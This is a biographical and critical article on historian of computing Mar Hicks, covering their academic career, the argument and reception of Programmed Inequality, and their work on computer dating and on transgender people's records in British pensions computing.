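# Mar Hicks: Career and Works of a Historian of Computing

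## Education, academic posts and professional roles

Mar Hicks is an American historian of technology who studies how computers, and the work and institutions around them, developed. Hicks has used staff files, government papers, trade advertisements and interviews with people who ran the machines to find out who did computing work, what it paid and who made the decisions. Hicks's best-known work is the 2017 book *Programmed Inequality*, about how Britain treated its women computer workers. Since 2023 Hicks has taught at the University of Virginia's School of Data Science.

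Hicks uses the pronoun "they". Until about 2018 they published as Marie Hicks, and reviews and university notices from those years use that name. While still in Illinois, Hicks listed their first name as "Marie (Mar)" in the directory Women Also Know History. The entry mentions a prize from 2018, so it dates from that year or later.

### Harvard, a computing job and Duke

Hicks earned a BA in modern European history from Harvard in 2000, with highest honors. The undergraduate thesis, *The Price of Excellence*, examined women's integration at Oxford and Harvard between 1964 and 1977, when men and women began to share colleges and halls of residence. Hicks had spent a year at Oxford as a visiting student. Hicks later wrote a chapter on the same subject for *Yards and Gates* (2004), a collection on gender at Harvard edited by the historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich.

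In an interview published with John Gilbey's 2017 review of *Programmed Inequality* in Times Higher Education, Hicks called their undergraduate years at Harvard "pretty miserable". They had expected a liberal university and found an establishment one. Hicks said they had previously thought of discrimination as something one person does to another, and at Harvard they first saw how institutions build it into their ordinary workings. Hicks was speaking seventeen years later, and the book makes much the same point about the British Civil Service, so writing it may have shaped the recollection. Still, the thesis topic suggests that Hicks was interested in the subject by 2000.

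After graduating, Hicks stayed at Harvard as a UNIX systems administrator in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. UNIX is a family of operating systems long common on university computers. A systems administrator maintains such computers by opening accounts, installing software, making backups, watching for intruders and fixing faults.

In that job, Hicks told Chicago magazine in 2017, nearly all the administrators of their own age were men and all the bosses were women. The younger staff found this odd, but the bosses explained that computing used to employ many more women. Hicks's mother had been a programmer, after leaving graduate study in astronomy at Harvard largely because people kept telling her that she was taking a man's place. With that background, Hicks told Katie Vaughn in *Reprogramming history* (2017), a University of Wisconsin–Madison interview, they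 had never thought much about the balance of men and women in the field. Illinois Tech Magazine's *The Fall of a Technology Empire* includes the same story, along with the bosses' warning that progress is not linear.

A university office led Hicks to ask why a field full of women had become a field of men, though Hicks does not treat that one office as proof about the whole industry. Hicks dates their interest in the history of computing itself to graduate school, where they found that nobody had really written about this change.

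Hicks earned an MA and a PhD in history at Duke University in North Carolina, and completed a graduate certificate in women's studies in 2003. They chose to study Britain partly for practical reasons, as a historian of Europe who spoke English natively and had already studied there. Hicks also thought that historians had overstudied the American computer industry and drawn conclusions from it that might not hold elsewhere. Britain had built Colossus, the electronic machine that helped break German codes during the Second World War, but its computer industry later all but vanished. Hicks first considered comparing Britain with the United States, but found so much in the British National Archives that contradicted the accepted story that they focused on Britain alone.

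Hicks (2009) is the dissertation *Compiling Inequalities: Computerization in the British Civil Service and Nationalized Industries, 1940–1979*. Alex Roland supervised it, and Ross Bassett, Susan Thorne and Robyn Wiegman were the other committee members. Hicks argued that labor problems, arising largely from ideas about gender, were a critical and overlooked reason why the government's computing plans failed. In the abstract, Hicks also acknowledged the role of American competition, weak export markets and misjudged needs. The 2017 book grew out of this research.

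The National Science Foundation and the Charles Babbage Institute, a center for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, gave grants for the work. Hicks held the institute's Tomash Fellowship in 2005–2006. An early article, "Repurposing Turing's Human Brake", appeared in the journal *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* in 2008. The mathematician Alan Turing used the term "human brake" for the delay when calculation had to wait for a human operator. His 1945 design for a computer would remove that delay by storing the program in the machine's memory. In the dissertation's opening pages, Hicks argues that stored programs reduced the delay at the machine itself, but that as computers moved into offices, it reappeared among the workers and organizations that a large system needed.

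### The order of the posts

American universities usually hire new scholars as assistant professors for a trial period of some years, then decide whether to grant them tenure, a permanent appointment that normally brings promotion to associate professor. Hicks's career followed this path, with a detour in the middle.

| Years | Institution | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Courses between 2004 and 2011 | North Carolina State University | Visiting assistant professor |
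| Courses between 2006 and 2008 | Duke University | Visiting assistant professor |
| 2011–2017 | Illinois Institute of Technology | Assistant professor |
| 2017–2018 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Assistant professor |
| 2018–2019 | National Humanities Center | Fellow, from Illinois |
| 2019 to at least fall 2022 | Illinois Institute of Technology | Associate professor, later or already with tenure |
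| From 2023 | University of Virginia | Associate professor with tenure |

The first two rows are the least certain. A visiting assistant professorship is a fixed-term post usually held after the doctorate, but every Duke course on Hicks's list predates the 2009 PhD, so Hicks probably did some of that teaching as a graduate student. Duke gave Hicks an instructorship fellowship for 2006–2007, which fits a course they taught there in fall 2006 on politics and sexuality in the modern West. At North Carolina State, Hicks taught courses on science and human values, then the history of technology from 2008 to 2011.

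Hicks taught at Illinois from fall 2011 to spring 2017, at Wisconsin in fall 2017 and spring 2018, and at Illinois again from fall 2019 to fall 2022, according to the list of courses in the University of Virginia's *Mar Hicks* profile, which gives the term and place of each. Biographies of Hicks name different posts, each correct for some date. Gray Area Festival's *Marie Hicks* (2017) lists an assistant professorship at Illinois, and AbeBooks' *Mar Hicks*, a bookseller's author page, lists one at Wisconsin. In their own biography, Hicks mentions a tenured associate professorship at Illinois.

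Notices from the time agree. Chicago magazine wrote in August 2017 that Hicks was at Wisconsin and "previously at" Illinois. Vaughn introduced a new assistant professor that September. In December Hicks gave a talk, "Searching for Genderqueerness in the Archive". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's notice, *History of Science Brown Bag* (2017), lists the talk under the Department of History.

A University of Wisconsin planning document (2016) scheduled the merger of the history of science department into History for July 1, 2017, before Hicks began teaching at the university. Hicks's post there therefore cannot have ended when the department closed, as one account of Hicks's career says, though the reorganization may have affected the job less directly.

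It is also unclear whether Hicks resigned from Illinois in 2017 or took leave. Chicago magazine's wording suggests a resignation, but Jennifer Clement's *Marie Hicks Appointed National Humanities Center Fellow*, an Illinois announcement of the 2018–2019 fellowship, gives 2011 as the year Hicks joined the faculty and mentions no gap. Clement calls Hicks an associate professor, while another version of the announcement, Illinois Tech's *The National Humanities Center Appoints Marie Hicks as 2018–19 Fellow*, calls Hicks an assistant professor. A promotion at about that time would explain the difference. Hicks was certainly an associate professor by October 2020, when Georgia Tech's *Graduate Forum* (2020) advertised a talk by them. The exact date of tenure is unknown.

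### Teaching history to engineers

Illinois Institute of Technology (Illinois Tech) is a private university in Chicago with a large engineering program. Most of Hicks's students were not going to become historians, and the courses reflect that. Hicks taught the history of computing, gender and technological change, digital labor, documentary film, and a course on disasters that ran at least five times. In fall 2016 they added Women in Computing History, which Illinois Tech Magazine described as a first for the university. Hicks told Vaughn that, as far as they knew, no earlier class anywhere had approached the history of computing through women's experience.

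Hicks wanted students to produce history as well as read it, and sent classes into the archives to find a story nobody had told yet, on the principle that history is more about what gets left out than what gets put in. In *Marie Hicks*, a profile for THATCamp, a series of informal meetings on technology and the humanities, Hicks described using digital tools to draw young engineers into historical research and to make rigorous work that the public might want to read. To that end, Hicks set up the Digital History Lab at Illinois Tech, where students could publish projects and reach people outside the classroom, on subjects from the history of pollution to women in computing. Hicks and their students also held occasional Wikipedia editing events to improve its coverage of women in science and technology.

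When Times Higher Education asked Hicks in 2017 what they would change about Illinois Tech, they said that history, philosophy and media studies should each have their own department instead of sharing one small "catch-all" humanities department. Hicks argued that the university's students will build infrastructure that others may depend on for decades or even centuries, and that they need a good understanding of history, which engineering courses often leave no room for. A year later, in Clement's announcement, Hicks thanked the same department and its college for treating the humanities as essential to engineering education. This does not show that Hicks had changed their mind about the structure, since people tend to be gracious in such announcements.

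### The National Humanities Center

Hicks returned to North Carolina in 2018–2019 for the fellowship at the National Humanities Center, an independent institute in Research Triangle Park that gives scholars a year away from teaching to write. The center chose 39 fellows that year from more than 500 applicants. Hicks's project, "Queer Users and the Digital State: A Prehistory of Algorithmic Bias", was about how government computer systems classified people long before anyone used the phrase "algorithmic bias" for unfair results from software.

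By the end of the year, according to the National Humanities Center's *Mar Hicks, 2018–2019*, Hicks had drafted four chapters of a book then titled *Digital Resistance: Hidden Histories of the Electronic Age*. They had also published two journal articles, written two book chapters and worked as co-editor on a journal issue and on the essay collection *Your Computer Is on Fire*, which came out in 2021. The book was still unpublished in October 2026, when Hicks described a work on resistance to large digital systems as upcoming.

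### The move to a school of data science

Hicks joined the University of Virginia's School of Data Science in 2023, one of 14 new faculty members there that year. In the university's *Q&A* (2023), Hicks said that people at the university had approached them and that the prospect of an interdisciplinary school had attracted them.

Most people associate data science with statistics and machine learning, so a historian is an unusual appointment in the field. When an interviewer asked how data science informed their research, Hicks objected that the question seemed to place their work outside the field. Hicks said that because data science is taking on problems from across universities and society, it must include researchers who study historical and social context, and must treat their work as part of its foundations, not as an extra. Hicks also thinks historical knowledge is useful outside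 the university, because people who know little about earlier technologies are more likely to trust the marketing of new ones.

A department that confined itself to statistical methods could accept everything Hicks said and still see no need for a historian, but Virginia's school has chosen a wider scope. According to the University of Virginia's *School of Data Science Welcomes 14 New Faculty in 2023*, the same group of recruits included a sociologist, a specialist in technology policy, a mathematician and a physicist.

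In 2017, at Illinois, Hicks wanted history to have its own department, with the money and independence that come with one. At Virginia, they instead argued for having historians inside a technical school. Both proposals would teach history to people who will build large systems, but under the second, historians would depend on colleagues from other fields to decide whom to hire and promote.

The University of Virginia now lists Hicks as Quantitative Foundation Associate Professor of Data Science, a post named after its donor. The university's job advertisement *Quantitative Foundation Associate or Distinguished Full Professor of Data Science* limits such posts to tenured associate professors and distinguished full professors. Hicks also leads a Digital History Lab at Virginia, which has the same name as the one in Chicago. In 2024 the university gave them a Research Achievement Award in the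 arts and humanities category (University of Virginia, *Mar Hicks Recipient of 2024 Research Achievement Award*).

### Editorial work and affiliations

Hicks is an associate editor of *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, a leading journal in the field, which published the Turing article in 2008. The IEEE is the main international association of electrical and electronics engineers. An associate editor typically handles individual submissions, finds experts to review them and advises the chief editor on whether to publish. Associate editors can also look for authors. Hicks used an email signature to invite anyone working on a related topic to ask about submitting an article, as seen in Coopersmith and Hicks (2024), *UVa Human Computer Project*, an exchange on a mailing list for historians of computing. Hicks held the role by January 2024, and Data & Society's *Mar Hicks* page still listed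 it in May 2026.

Hicks had joined the Society for the History of Technology, the field's main scholarly association, by the time they finished their doctorate. They have also served on its executive committee, though the dates are uncertain.

Hicks has been an outside associate of three research centers. Hicks spoke at Data & Society, an independent institute in New York that studies the social effects of technology, in April 2017 and was an affiliate there in May 2026. The January 2024 signature also lists Hicks as a research affiliate of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and a member of the Scholars' Council at UCLA's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry. These two roles may have lapsed by 2026, since neither has been confirmed as recently as the one at Data & Society.

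## Programmed Inequality: the argument, the evidence and the reception

In 1944 Britain led the world in electronic computing, but thirty years later its computer industry had almost disappeared. In *Programmed Inequality: How Britain Discarded Women Technologists and Lost Its Edge in Computing* (2017), Hicks tries to explain why, arguing that the British government, the country's largest computer user, passed over the women who already knew how to run and program its machines. To cope with the shortage of skilled staff that followed, the government pushed manufacturers into building a kind of computer that few customers wanted by the time it was ready.

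Hicks had published parts of this research in 2010. A chapter on the British government, "Meritocracy and Feminization in Conflict", appeared in *Gender Codes*, the historian Thomas Misa's collection on why women were leaving computing. *Only the Clothes Changed* (Hicks, 2010), an article, compared the women in advertisements for data processing equipment with the women who operated it in British offices. Manufacturers wanted buyers to know that staff would be cheap. The MIT Press Reader's *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers* quotes a Powers Magazine writer who called hiring trained women "the conventional method" when discussing the cost of a new electronic machine. Hicks concluded that the images in advertisements reflected women's position as low-paid, supposedly unskilled workers and may have helped to keep them there.

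### From Colossus to the machine operator class

Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, operated the Colossus machines at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center. The job took mechanical aptitude, memory, mental arithmetic and stamina, according to Miltner's *Girls Who Coded* (2019), a review essay on Hicks's book and two others. After the war the government dismantled the machines and required the operators to keep their work secret, so they could not cite this experience when they looked for other work. When the story began to come out in the 1970s, people assumed that the women had only done low-level support. Hicks found the same assumption in recent museum displays. One described the Wrens as "tending" the machines, and Bletchley Park showed the only surviving photograph of a Colossus in use without naming the operators, Dorothy Du Boisson and Elsie Booker.

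The postwar welfare state needed a great deal of calculation, for taxes and the National Health Service among other things. To get it done cheaply, the Treasury created the machine operator class, a low-paid Civil Service grade for the people, almost all of them women, who ran calculating machines and later computers. In an essay for Technology's Stories (2017), Hicks explains that separate entrance and promotion exams kept these women apart from the rest of a service that prided itself on merit. In 1946 the government had dropped its marriage bar, which required women to resign when they married, but officials still assumed that the women in the new grade would soon leave to have families, so they offered them little chance of promotion.

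Hicks describes the grade as a way of deskilling work, which here means classifying a job as needing less skill than it did and paying less for it. Megan Finn, reviewing the book in *Information & Culture*, points out that the grade also gave departments a reason to break other work down into tasks that these low-paid operators could do.

Gilbey gives the 1953 pay scales for senior machine operators. A man started at £460 a year and could rise to £570. A woman with the same skills and duties started at £385 and could rise to £460, a man's starting pay. The gap widened with experience, from £75 (about 16% of the man's pay) to £110 (about 19%).

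### Equal pay and the "excluded grades"

The government introduced equal pay in the Civil Service in 1955, but only between men and women in equivalent grades. The few men among the machine operators were dwindling, and officials argued that the men's rate was hardly ever used. Hicks (2019), in *Women's work*, an essay for the New Statesman, explains that the lower women's rate therefore became the market rate for the job. Civil servants came to call such grades the "excluded grades". *Women Computers & Typists*, a web page about women at a British punched-card company, quotes Hicks's figure that equal pay did nothing for 54% of women civil servants. That figure covers all grades confined to women, not just machine operators.

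Hicks uses "feminization of labor" to mean that people come to see a kind of work as women's work, and employers pay and rank it on that basis. Private industry did this too. IBM's British branch measured the manufacture of computers in "girl hours", which cost less than "man hours". Parliament passed a general Equal Pay Act in 1970 but gave employers until the end of 1975 to comply. In the essay review *Computers and Computing in Society* (2019), Schafer notes Hicks's argument that many employers used those five years to reorganize jobs so that nobody could compare women's work with men's.

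Low pay saved the government money in the short run, but it also made machine work unattractive to men, which became a problem when the government decided it wanted men to do the work.

### Replacing trained women with untrained men

In the 1960s computers moved from specialist calculation into the ordinary running of government and industry. Harold Wilson, prime minister from 1964, had promised that technology would remake the country. Hicks argues that managers came to see computing work very differently, though the work itself had changed little. They now wanted future managers in charge of the machines, and women were not supposed to manage men. Hicks calls the result technocracy, rule by people whose authority rests on control of technical systems. In Hicks's account, those at the top used computers to strengthen the old order of gender and class in British offices.

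Hicks's best-known example is a woman who in 1959 was programming, operating and testing all the computers in a major government computing center. She also had to train two young men who had none of the required technical skills. After about a year they moved up into management, and her employers demoted her to their assistant. Her supervisors wrote to one another about when she might marry, hoping that marriage would solve the problem of what to do with her. This happened several years before computing rose in status, which Hicks dates to the mid-to-late 1960s, so managers already preferred men for senior posts. Computing's new prestige led them to prefer men also for jobs they had been content to leave to women.

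Women's retreat was uneven. Boeva (2019), in *Marie Hicks. Programmed Inequality*, notes that the labor shortage of the early 1960s brought many women into higher-ranked positions, and that officials saw this as a threat to men's careers.

Stephanie Shirley's career is evidence of the skills that employers were turning away. Shirley worked at the Post Office Research Station, where engineers had built Colossus, and later learned that men on a promotions board had resigned rather than consider her case. In 1962 she founded a software company, Freelance Programmers, and recruited women who had left computing when they married or had children. Its clients included government departments and large companies. Working from home, Ann Moffatt led the team that programmed Concorde's flight recorder, and she eventually managed more than 300 home-based programmers. Shirley always had more applicants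 than jobs. This shows that Britain had capable programmers whom other employers were not using, though it is hard to tell from one firm how much of the national shortage they could have filled.

### From a labor shortage to ICL

Ambitious young men often did not want the jobs because computing still looked like a backwater. Most of those trained at great expense left within a year for better jobs in other fields. Officials lowered the technical standards to attract more of the men they wanted, which made things worse. In a 2017 interview with The Guardian, Hicks said that shortages persisted "once women were thrown away".

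By the late 1960s, in Hicks's account, senior civil servants had given up on finding enough suitable men and decided to reduce the number of computer workers they needed. A few very large mainframes, central computers that served whole organizations, would let a small, trusted staff control the work. In 1968 the government pressed the largest remaining British computer manufacturers into merging to form International Computers Limited (ICL). According to Hicks, ministers wanted a company that would supply these centralized machines and let the government influence their design.

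ICL delivered the new product line in the mid-1970s, as customers were turning to smaller, decentralized systems. The government no longer wanted the machines either, and withdrew the support it had promised.

One detail in the 2019 essay is out of order. Hicks describes a strike by women who punched data for the new value-added tax (VAT) system, then the decision to centralize, as if it followed. Britain introduced VAT in 1973, so the strike cannot have led to the 1968 merger. In Finn's summary of the book, strikes come after the merger and show how vulnerable a centralized system was. That order makes more sense and does not weaken the main argument.

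The connection between staffing and mainframes is harder to establish. In the 1960s most large organizations that bought a computer bought a mainframe, regardless of who operated it. The shortage may better explain why the British government wanted such extreme centralization, and held to the idea for so long, than why it chose mainframes.

### The sources, and women as a class

Hicks drew on internal government papers, some of them recently opened, and on employment records, trade union records, company archives including ICL's, programming manuals, staff magazines and advertisements. They also interviewed women who had worked with computers in the 1960s. This combination is one of the book's strengths because pay scales show what the government did, internal letters often show why, and interviews give the operators' side, which officials had little reason to write down. Gilbey singles out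 a 1961 government report according to which it was "evident to common sense" that women did not regard a career as an alternative to marriage and motherhood.

The evidence is strongest on government offices. Universities, where much of Britain's computing innovation took place, are less prominent in it.

Most earlier work on women in computing told the stories of individual forgotten pioneers, but Hicks treats women as a class of workers. Miltner gives three reasons for this choice. Hicks wanted to get away from histories of brilliant individuals and their inventions. Hicks also rejected the idea that computing had ever been a meritocracy, since employers valued the same skill differently depending on the worker's gender, class, race, nationality and sexuality. Finally, books about forgotten women pioneers can easily glorify computing skill, which Hicks wanted to avoid.

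Miltner compares this with Janet Abbate's *Recoding Gender* (2012), on women in British and American computing. Abbate wrote that hers was "not a story of oppression and failure" and emphasized women who had built successful careers. Miltner prefers Hicks's approach because it explains how institutions held women back as a group. It also suits the subject, because a pay grade applies to a whole group, so one woman's success does not show that it was harmless. Many of the workers Hicks studied never called themselves programmers, even when they programmed.

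### Reviews and prizes

The reviews were mostly very favorable. Gilbey, who had worked for many years in public sector computing, called the book "a sophisticated work of scholarship" and wrote that it made him reconsider his own conduct. He recalled that trade shows in the 1980s used scantily dressed women to attract customers, and admitted that he had known it was wrong and done nothing. Miltner found the analysis "original and convincing". Chaudhuri (2019), in *Book Review*, credited Hicks with extending the history of gender in computing to the political economy of work and technology. Finn recommended the book for courses but warned that two chapters cover Civil Service bureaucracy in great detail and may test the patience of readers who aren't interested in it.

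The book won five prizes, which Hicks lists on their website.

| Prize | Year | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| Wadsworth Prize | 2017 | Business Archives Council (Britain) |
| PROSE Award for History of Science, Technology, and Medicine | 2018 | Association of American Publishers |
| Sally Hacker Prize | 2018 | Society for the History of Technology |
| Stansky Prize | 2018 | North American Conference on British Studies |
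| Herbert Baxter Adams Prize | 2019 | American Historical Association |

The Wadsworth Prize is perhaps the most telling of these, because it recognises work in British business history, and business historians know the other explanations for the British computer industry's decline.

### Did discrimination destroy the industry?

The bluntest criticism comes from the LEO Computers Society, which preserves the history of LEO, an early business computer that the catering company J. Lyons built for its own offices. In its entry on the book, the society calls the research good and the account "in many ways fascinating", but considers the hypothesis in the title "at best dubious", without giving reasons. Among the journal reviewers, Finn and Boeva summarize the causal argument without testing it against alternatives, and Miltner accepts it.

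American competition and weak exports are obvious rival explanations for the British industry's decline, and Hicks had acknowledged both in the dissertation. American manufacturers, above all IBM, could spread the cost of developing new machines over a much larger home market. Merger policy is another possible cause, but it is already part of Hicks's argument, which is that the government forced the merger partly because of the labor shortage. A critic would have to show that ministers would have pressed for the merger without the shortage, perhaps to create a company big enough to compete with IBM.

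American employers discriminated against women too, and the American industry flourished. If sexism was enough to ruin a computer industry, it should have done more damage there. Miltner's comparison of the two countries offers Hicks the best answer. The British state controlled much of the country's computerization and wrote discrimination into its job grades, while in the United States many institutions bought and developed computers, and discrimination was less rigid. One government's mistakes could therefore do more harm in Britain. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes Britain's failure to discrimination and central control together. It also weakens Hicks's frequent warning that the United States risks repeating that failure. France and West Germany would be a good test, since their manufacturers also struggled against IBM but their civil services were different from Britain's.

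In the 2017 interview that appeared with Gilbey's review, Hicks said that they had been following the change from women's to men's work through the archives and that it led them, "to my surprise", to the industry's collapse. Asked whether readers would accept the argument, Hicks said that it did not distort the facts and that people in computing had generally been receptive, though some might not want to believe such a depressing story. This is a fair defense of the research, but it does not address the objection that other causes mattered more.

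How much the objection matters depends on the version of the thesis. The subtitle refers only to a lost edge. Finn, however, quotes Hicks as writing that the state's actions "destroyed the British computer industry", and the abstract of *When Winning Is Losing* (Hicks, 2018) attributes the lost lead to discarding women and mentions no other cause. Writers also disagree about when the industry collapsed. Penguin Random House's page for the book describes it as "all but extinct" by 1974, Gilbey puts its failure at the end of the 1970s, and Miltner puts it in the 1980s. Hicks's evidence makes a strong case that the government wasted skilled staff and worsened its own shortage, and a reasonable one that this affected what it asked ICL to build, but it does not show that a British industry with fairer employers would have survived competition from IBM.

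### Misa's American data

Hicks describes the 1960s and 1970s as the period when computing in Britain became men's work. Misa, who edited *Gender Codes*, has since collected figures that contradict the common belief that the same thing happened in the United States.

Misa (2021), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, used records of more than 50,000 people, mostly from 1950 to 1980. The records came from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and from six user groups, where organizations that owned the same make of computer or software met to exchange programs and solve problems. Misa inferred gender from first names, helped by titles such as "Mrs" and Social Security records of American names. He could classify 80% to 100% of user-group attendees.

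In 1948 the ACM's lists named 27 women and 330 men, so women were 7.6% of the total. Women's share of American computing stayed at about 10% or less until around 1960, then rose to between 12% and 20% in the user groups by the end of the 1970s. One user group was an exception: among owners of Digital Equipment computers, women's share fell slightly, from 9.5% in 1968 to 8.2% in 1976. Overall growth was faster still up to the mid-1980s, when women made up 38% of the white-collar computing workforce. Their share then fell to 27% by 2011.

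Misa concludes that men did not drive women out of American computing in the 1960s, and that the present imbalance began in the 1980s. *Dynamics of Gender Bias within Computer Science* (Misa, 2024) found that women's share of research authorship grew in all 13 of the ACM's founding special interest groups between 1970 and 2000. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (Misa, 2025) found that their share rose from under 10% to over 20% at a leading software engineering conference between 1976 and 2010.

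In *Women's Participation in Computing* (2024), Misa criticizes what he calls the "making programming masculine" conjecture, named after a chapter by the historian Nathan Ensmenger. He does not direct this criticism at Hicks. The 2021 article does not cite Hicks, and the 2024 study of the ACM cites *Programmed Inequality* only in a footnote, among works on how gender bias arises. Where Misa has described Hicks's argument, he has noted that it covers operators and technicians as well as programmers, and he has not disputed its claims about Britain.

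The figures do correct some of what others have taken from the book. A review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) dates the departure of women from the American computing workforce to the end of the Second World War, about forty years too early by Misa's count. The figures also suggest that Hicks's bosses at Harvard, who recalled around 2000 that computing used to employ many more women, could well have been thinking of the 1980s.

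The figures prove much less about Britain. They cover another country, where the government had no equivalent of the machine operator class. They also cover people whose employers sent them to professional meetings, which machine operators probably seldom attended. Leaving out such workers can greatly lower women's share. In an American industry survey that Misa cites, women were 41% of information technology workers in 1996 with data entry staff and computer operators included, and 25% without them. A rising share of women among professionals is also weak evidence of whether employers let them manage anyone, which is central to Hicks's account.

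The American data might even support Hicks's argument that Britain wasted an advantage, if American employers were hiring more women while the British government was replacing them. But no one has yet applied Misa's method to Britain, and the comparison needs a count of women in Civil Service computing jobs, by grade and year, from the 1950s to the 1970s.

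## Computer dating, transgender records and Your Computer Is on Fire

*Programmed Inequality* is about the people who ran British computers. In two articles from the same years, Hicks wrote about people whose details went into the machines: single people looking for a partner, and transgender citizens who wanted the government to correct their records.

### Computer dating

*Computer Love* (Hicks, 2016) disputes two common claims in popular histories of computer dating: that it began with Operation Match, which students at Harvard started in 1965, and that it revolutionized how people met. Hicks drew mostly on newspapers, above all The Times of London, along with advertisements, computer company magazines and a founder's memoir. Hicks retold this history for general readers in "The Mother of All Swipes" (2017), an article in the technology magazine Logic.

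To use Operation Match, a student paid $3 and filled in a 75-question form, according to the Computer History Museum's *Dating in a Digital World*. The form asked about attractiveness and sexual attitudes, but also about social class and family income, as the museum's *Making Your Match* notes. The company's leaflet, which the museum put online as Operation Match (2020), describes how the matching worked. In one part of the form, students answered every question twice, once about themselves and once about their ideal date, so that the company could match them with the kind of person they wanted, not just someone similar. The answers went into the memory of an IBM 7090. The program then compared each student with everyone of the opposite sex in the same area and selected the five or more best matches. The answers stayed in memory, so students who applied early could receive more names as others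 joined.

Hicks found that Joan Ball, a woman in London, had started a computer dating service earlier. Ball came from the working-class East End and already ran a marriage bureau, a business that introduced people who wanted to marry. After hearing of a Swiss computer dating service, she set up the St. James Computer Dating Service. In 1965 she merged it with a marriage bureau run by another woman, and the new company traded as Com-Pat.

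| | Com-Pat | Operation Match |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1964 (as St. James) | 1965 |
| Founders | Joan Ball | Jeffrey Tarr and fellow students |
| Customers | Adults seeking marriage, including divorced and widowed people | College students |
| Size | 2,500 clients at the outset | About 70,000 questionnaires in its second year |
| Main feature of the form | Clients listed what they would not tolerate | Students described themselves and their ideal date |

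The 1964 date rests on Ball's memoir, published fifty years later, and a company record from 1964 would settle it. The earliest advertisement that Hicks found in The Times is from August 1966, after Operation Match had started. Hicks has a good explanation for the gap. Many newspapers suspected that marriage bureaus and dating firms were fronts for something immoral and refused to advertise them, so Com-Pat bought time on the illegal "pirate" radio stations that broadcast pop music from ships off the English coast. In *From IBM to Hinge*, a University of Virginia interview, Hicks mentions hearing one of these advertisements on a bootleg recording. They also say that Ball bought the business that became Com-Pat from a predecessor, which does not quite fit the merger in the 2016 article.

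Hicks calls Ball's service the first in Britain or the United States. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, went further and credited Ball with the world's first, but the Swiss service that gave her the idea seems to rule that out.

Hicks argues more broadly that computer dating reproduced existing rules about who should marry whom. Com-Pat's director told The Times that the computer could spare clients the embarrassment of meeting people of the wrong background, nationality, politics or religion. When a London woman married a recent Italian immigrant she had met through the service, newspapers treated the match as a curiosity. At Harvard, Operation Match's founders sold young men a way to meet women while opposing the admission of women students to the main undergraduate library. The services also assumed their customers were heterosexual. Hicks's first British example of software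 that offered same-sex matches is from the mid-1980s.

Having a woman in charge made some difference. Com-Pat welcomed divorced people, who still faced a stigma, and tried to arrange a few lasting matches. Its rival Dateline, which the young engineering graduate John Patterson founded in 1967, made its money by continually adding customers. Some women who paid Dateline received no matches, or ones unrelated to their answers. But Ball was as conservative as the men about mixing people of different backgrounds. Dateline bought her company in 1974.

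Hicks has stronger evidence of what the companies promised than of what their systems did, and has no figures on whether couples who met by computer were more alike than couples who met at work or through friends. If Dateline's matches were as haphazard as its customers complained, its questionnaire cannot have sorted people very well. Hicks partly answers this objection by arguing that the choice of customers mattered more than the questions or the program. A service that recruited only at elite colleges would produce couples of similar background however it paired them. This argument is convincing, but such recruiting would have the same effect without a computer.

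Historians of computing had paid little attention to sexuality, and Hicks also wanted to show them that it belonged in their subject. Hicks used government records to make that case in the next article.

### Transgender citizens and the pensions computer

*Hacking the Cis-tem* (Hicks, 2019) is about how the British welfare state treated transgender people as it computerized its records. The title is a pun on "cis", meaning not transgender. The main sources are Treasury and pensions files in the National Archives, most of which opened only after Hicks made repeated freedom of information requests. The archives had blacked out the names of some officials but not those of the transgender people, and Hicks named only people whom newspapers had already identified.

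A civil servant's recorded sex affected their pay. In 1958 Jonathan Ferguson, a technical writer at the Ministry of Supply, announced his change of sex, and his employer moved him to a better-paid grade for the same work. The Treasury avoided saying anything that might lead him to claim the men's rate for his earlier years. Admiralty officials advised a trans woman to delay official recognition until equal pay arrived, because her pay would otherwise fall.

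For most other workers the difficulty was the National Insurance card, which recorded their contributions toward a pension and other benefits. The card gave their name and sex, and they had to show it to employers, so a transgender person with an uncorrected card could find it very hard to get a job. From 1954 onward, hundreds of transgender people wrote to the Ministry of Pensions asking for a change.

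The ministry often agreed, but officials held that nobody could change sex, so an applicant had to find two witnesses, usually including a doctor, to swear that the original birth record contained an error. Officials tended to favor applicants with white-collar jobs. They also kept handwritten lists of applicants and shared them with government doctors, who wanted them for research.

Meanwhile, the ministry was building one of the largest computer installations in the country. Its EMIDEC 2400 mainframe, which the Queen Mother inaugurated in 1962, was meant to handle more than 32 million accounts, though the full conversion took years. By 1975, officials had stopped changing the cards, even though, in Hicks's view, computerization should have made records easier to correct.

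Officials told applicants that the card no longer mattered, because contributions now depended on earnings, at mostly equal rates for men and women, and workers only had to give an employer their name and number. An internal memo from June 1975 contains another reason, which was that a corrected card might encourage a trans woman to believe that the department accepted her change of sex, and to claim a woman's benefits. Hicks points out that officials dismissed the card as too unimportant to correct while treating a corrected one as too powerful to issue. Sex still mattered to the pension itself, since women could draw it at 60 and men only at 65.

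The computer also tracked the people whose requests officials were refusing. By 1980 the account of every known transgender person carried an indicator that made it fail a "compatibility check". The computer then dropped the account from normal processing, and a special section dealt with it by hand. Another memo from that year mentions standard instructions for "run of the mill" cases. Hicks argues that if officials could write such instructions for staff, they could have had them written into the program.

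Hicks calls the episode an early case of algorithmic bias because people chose to program the software to treat one group as errors. Officials then used the new system to justify withdrawing help they had previously given.

The files clearly show both the rule and the refusals, but the purpose of the indicator is less certain. Hicks concludes that officials intended it to make benefits more likely to be late or refused. But the ministry had long kept junior staff from seeing these files because they were sensitive, and a special section would also have hidden a person's history from ordinary clerks. Officials may have wanted both to obstruct claims and to protect privacy. Hicks gives no count of delayed and refused claims, which would show how much harm the procedure did. The clearest evidence also comes from the mid-1970s and 1980, well after the first computers arrived, and for much of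 the earlier period the ministry was still correcting cards.

In the abstract of a related chapter, Hicks describes the applicants' efforts as digital labor done "off the clock" to protect their livelihoods. This broadens the history of computing work to include people who weren't employed to do it. In a similarly titled 2025 article, *Wrapped Up in the Cis-Tem*, Andersen complains that critics of algorithms rarely go beyond the idea of bias when they write about transgender people. Hicks's article uses that idea but also covers wages and access to work.

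The IEEE Computer Society gave "Hacking the Cis-tem" its best paper award for 2019 in the *Annals*. The University of Virginia dates the award to December 2020.

### *Your Computer Is on Fire*

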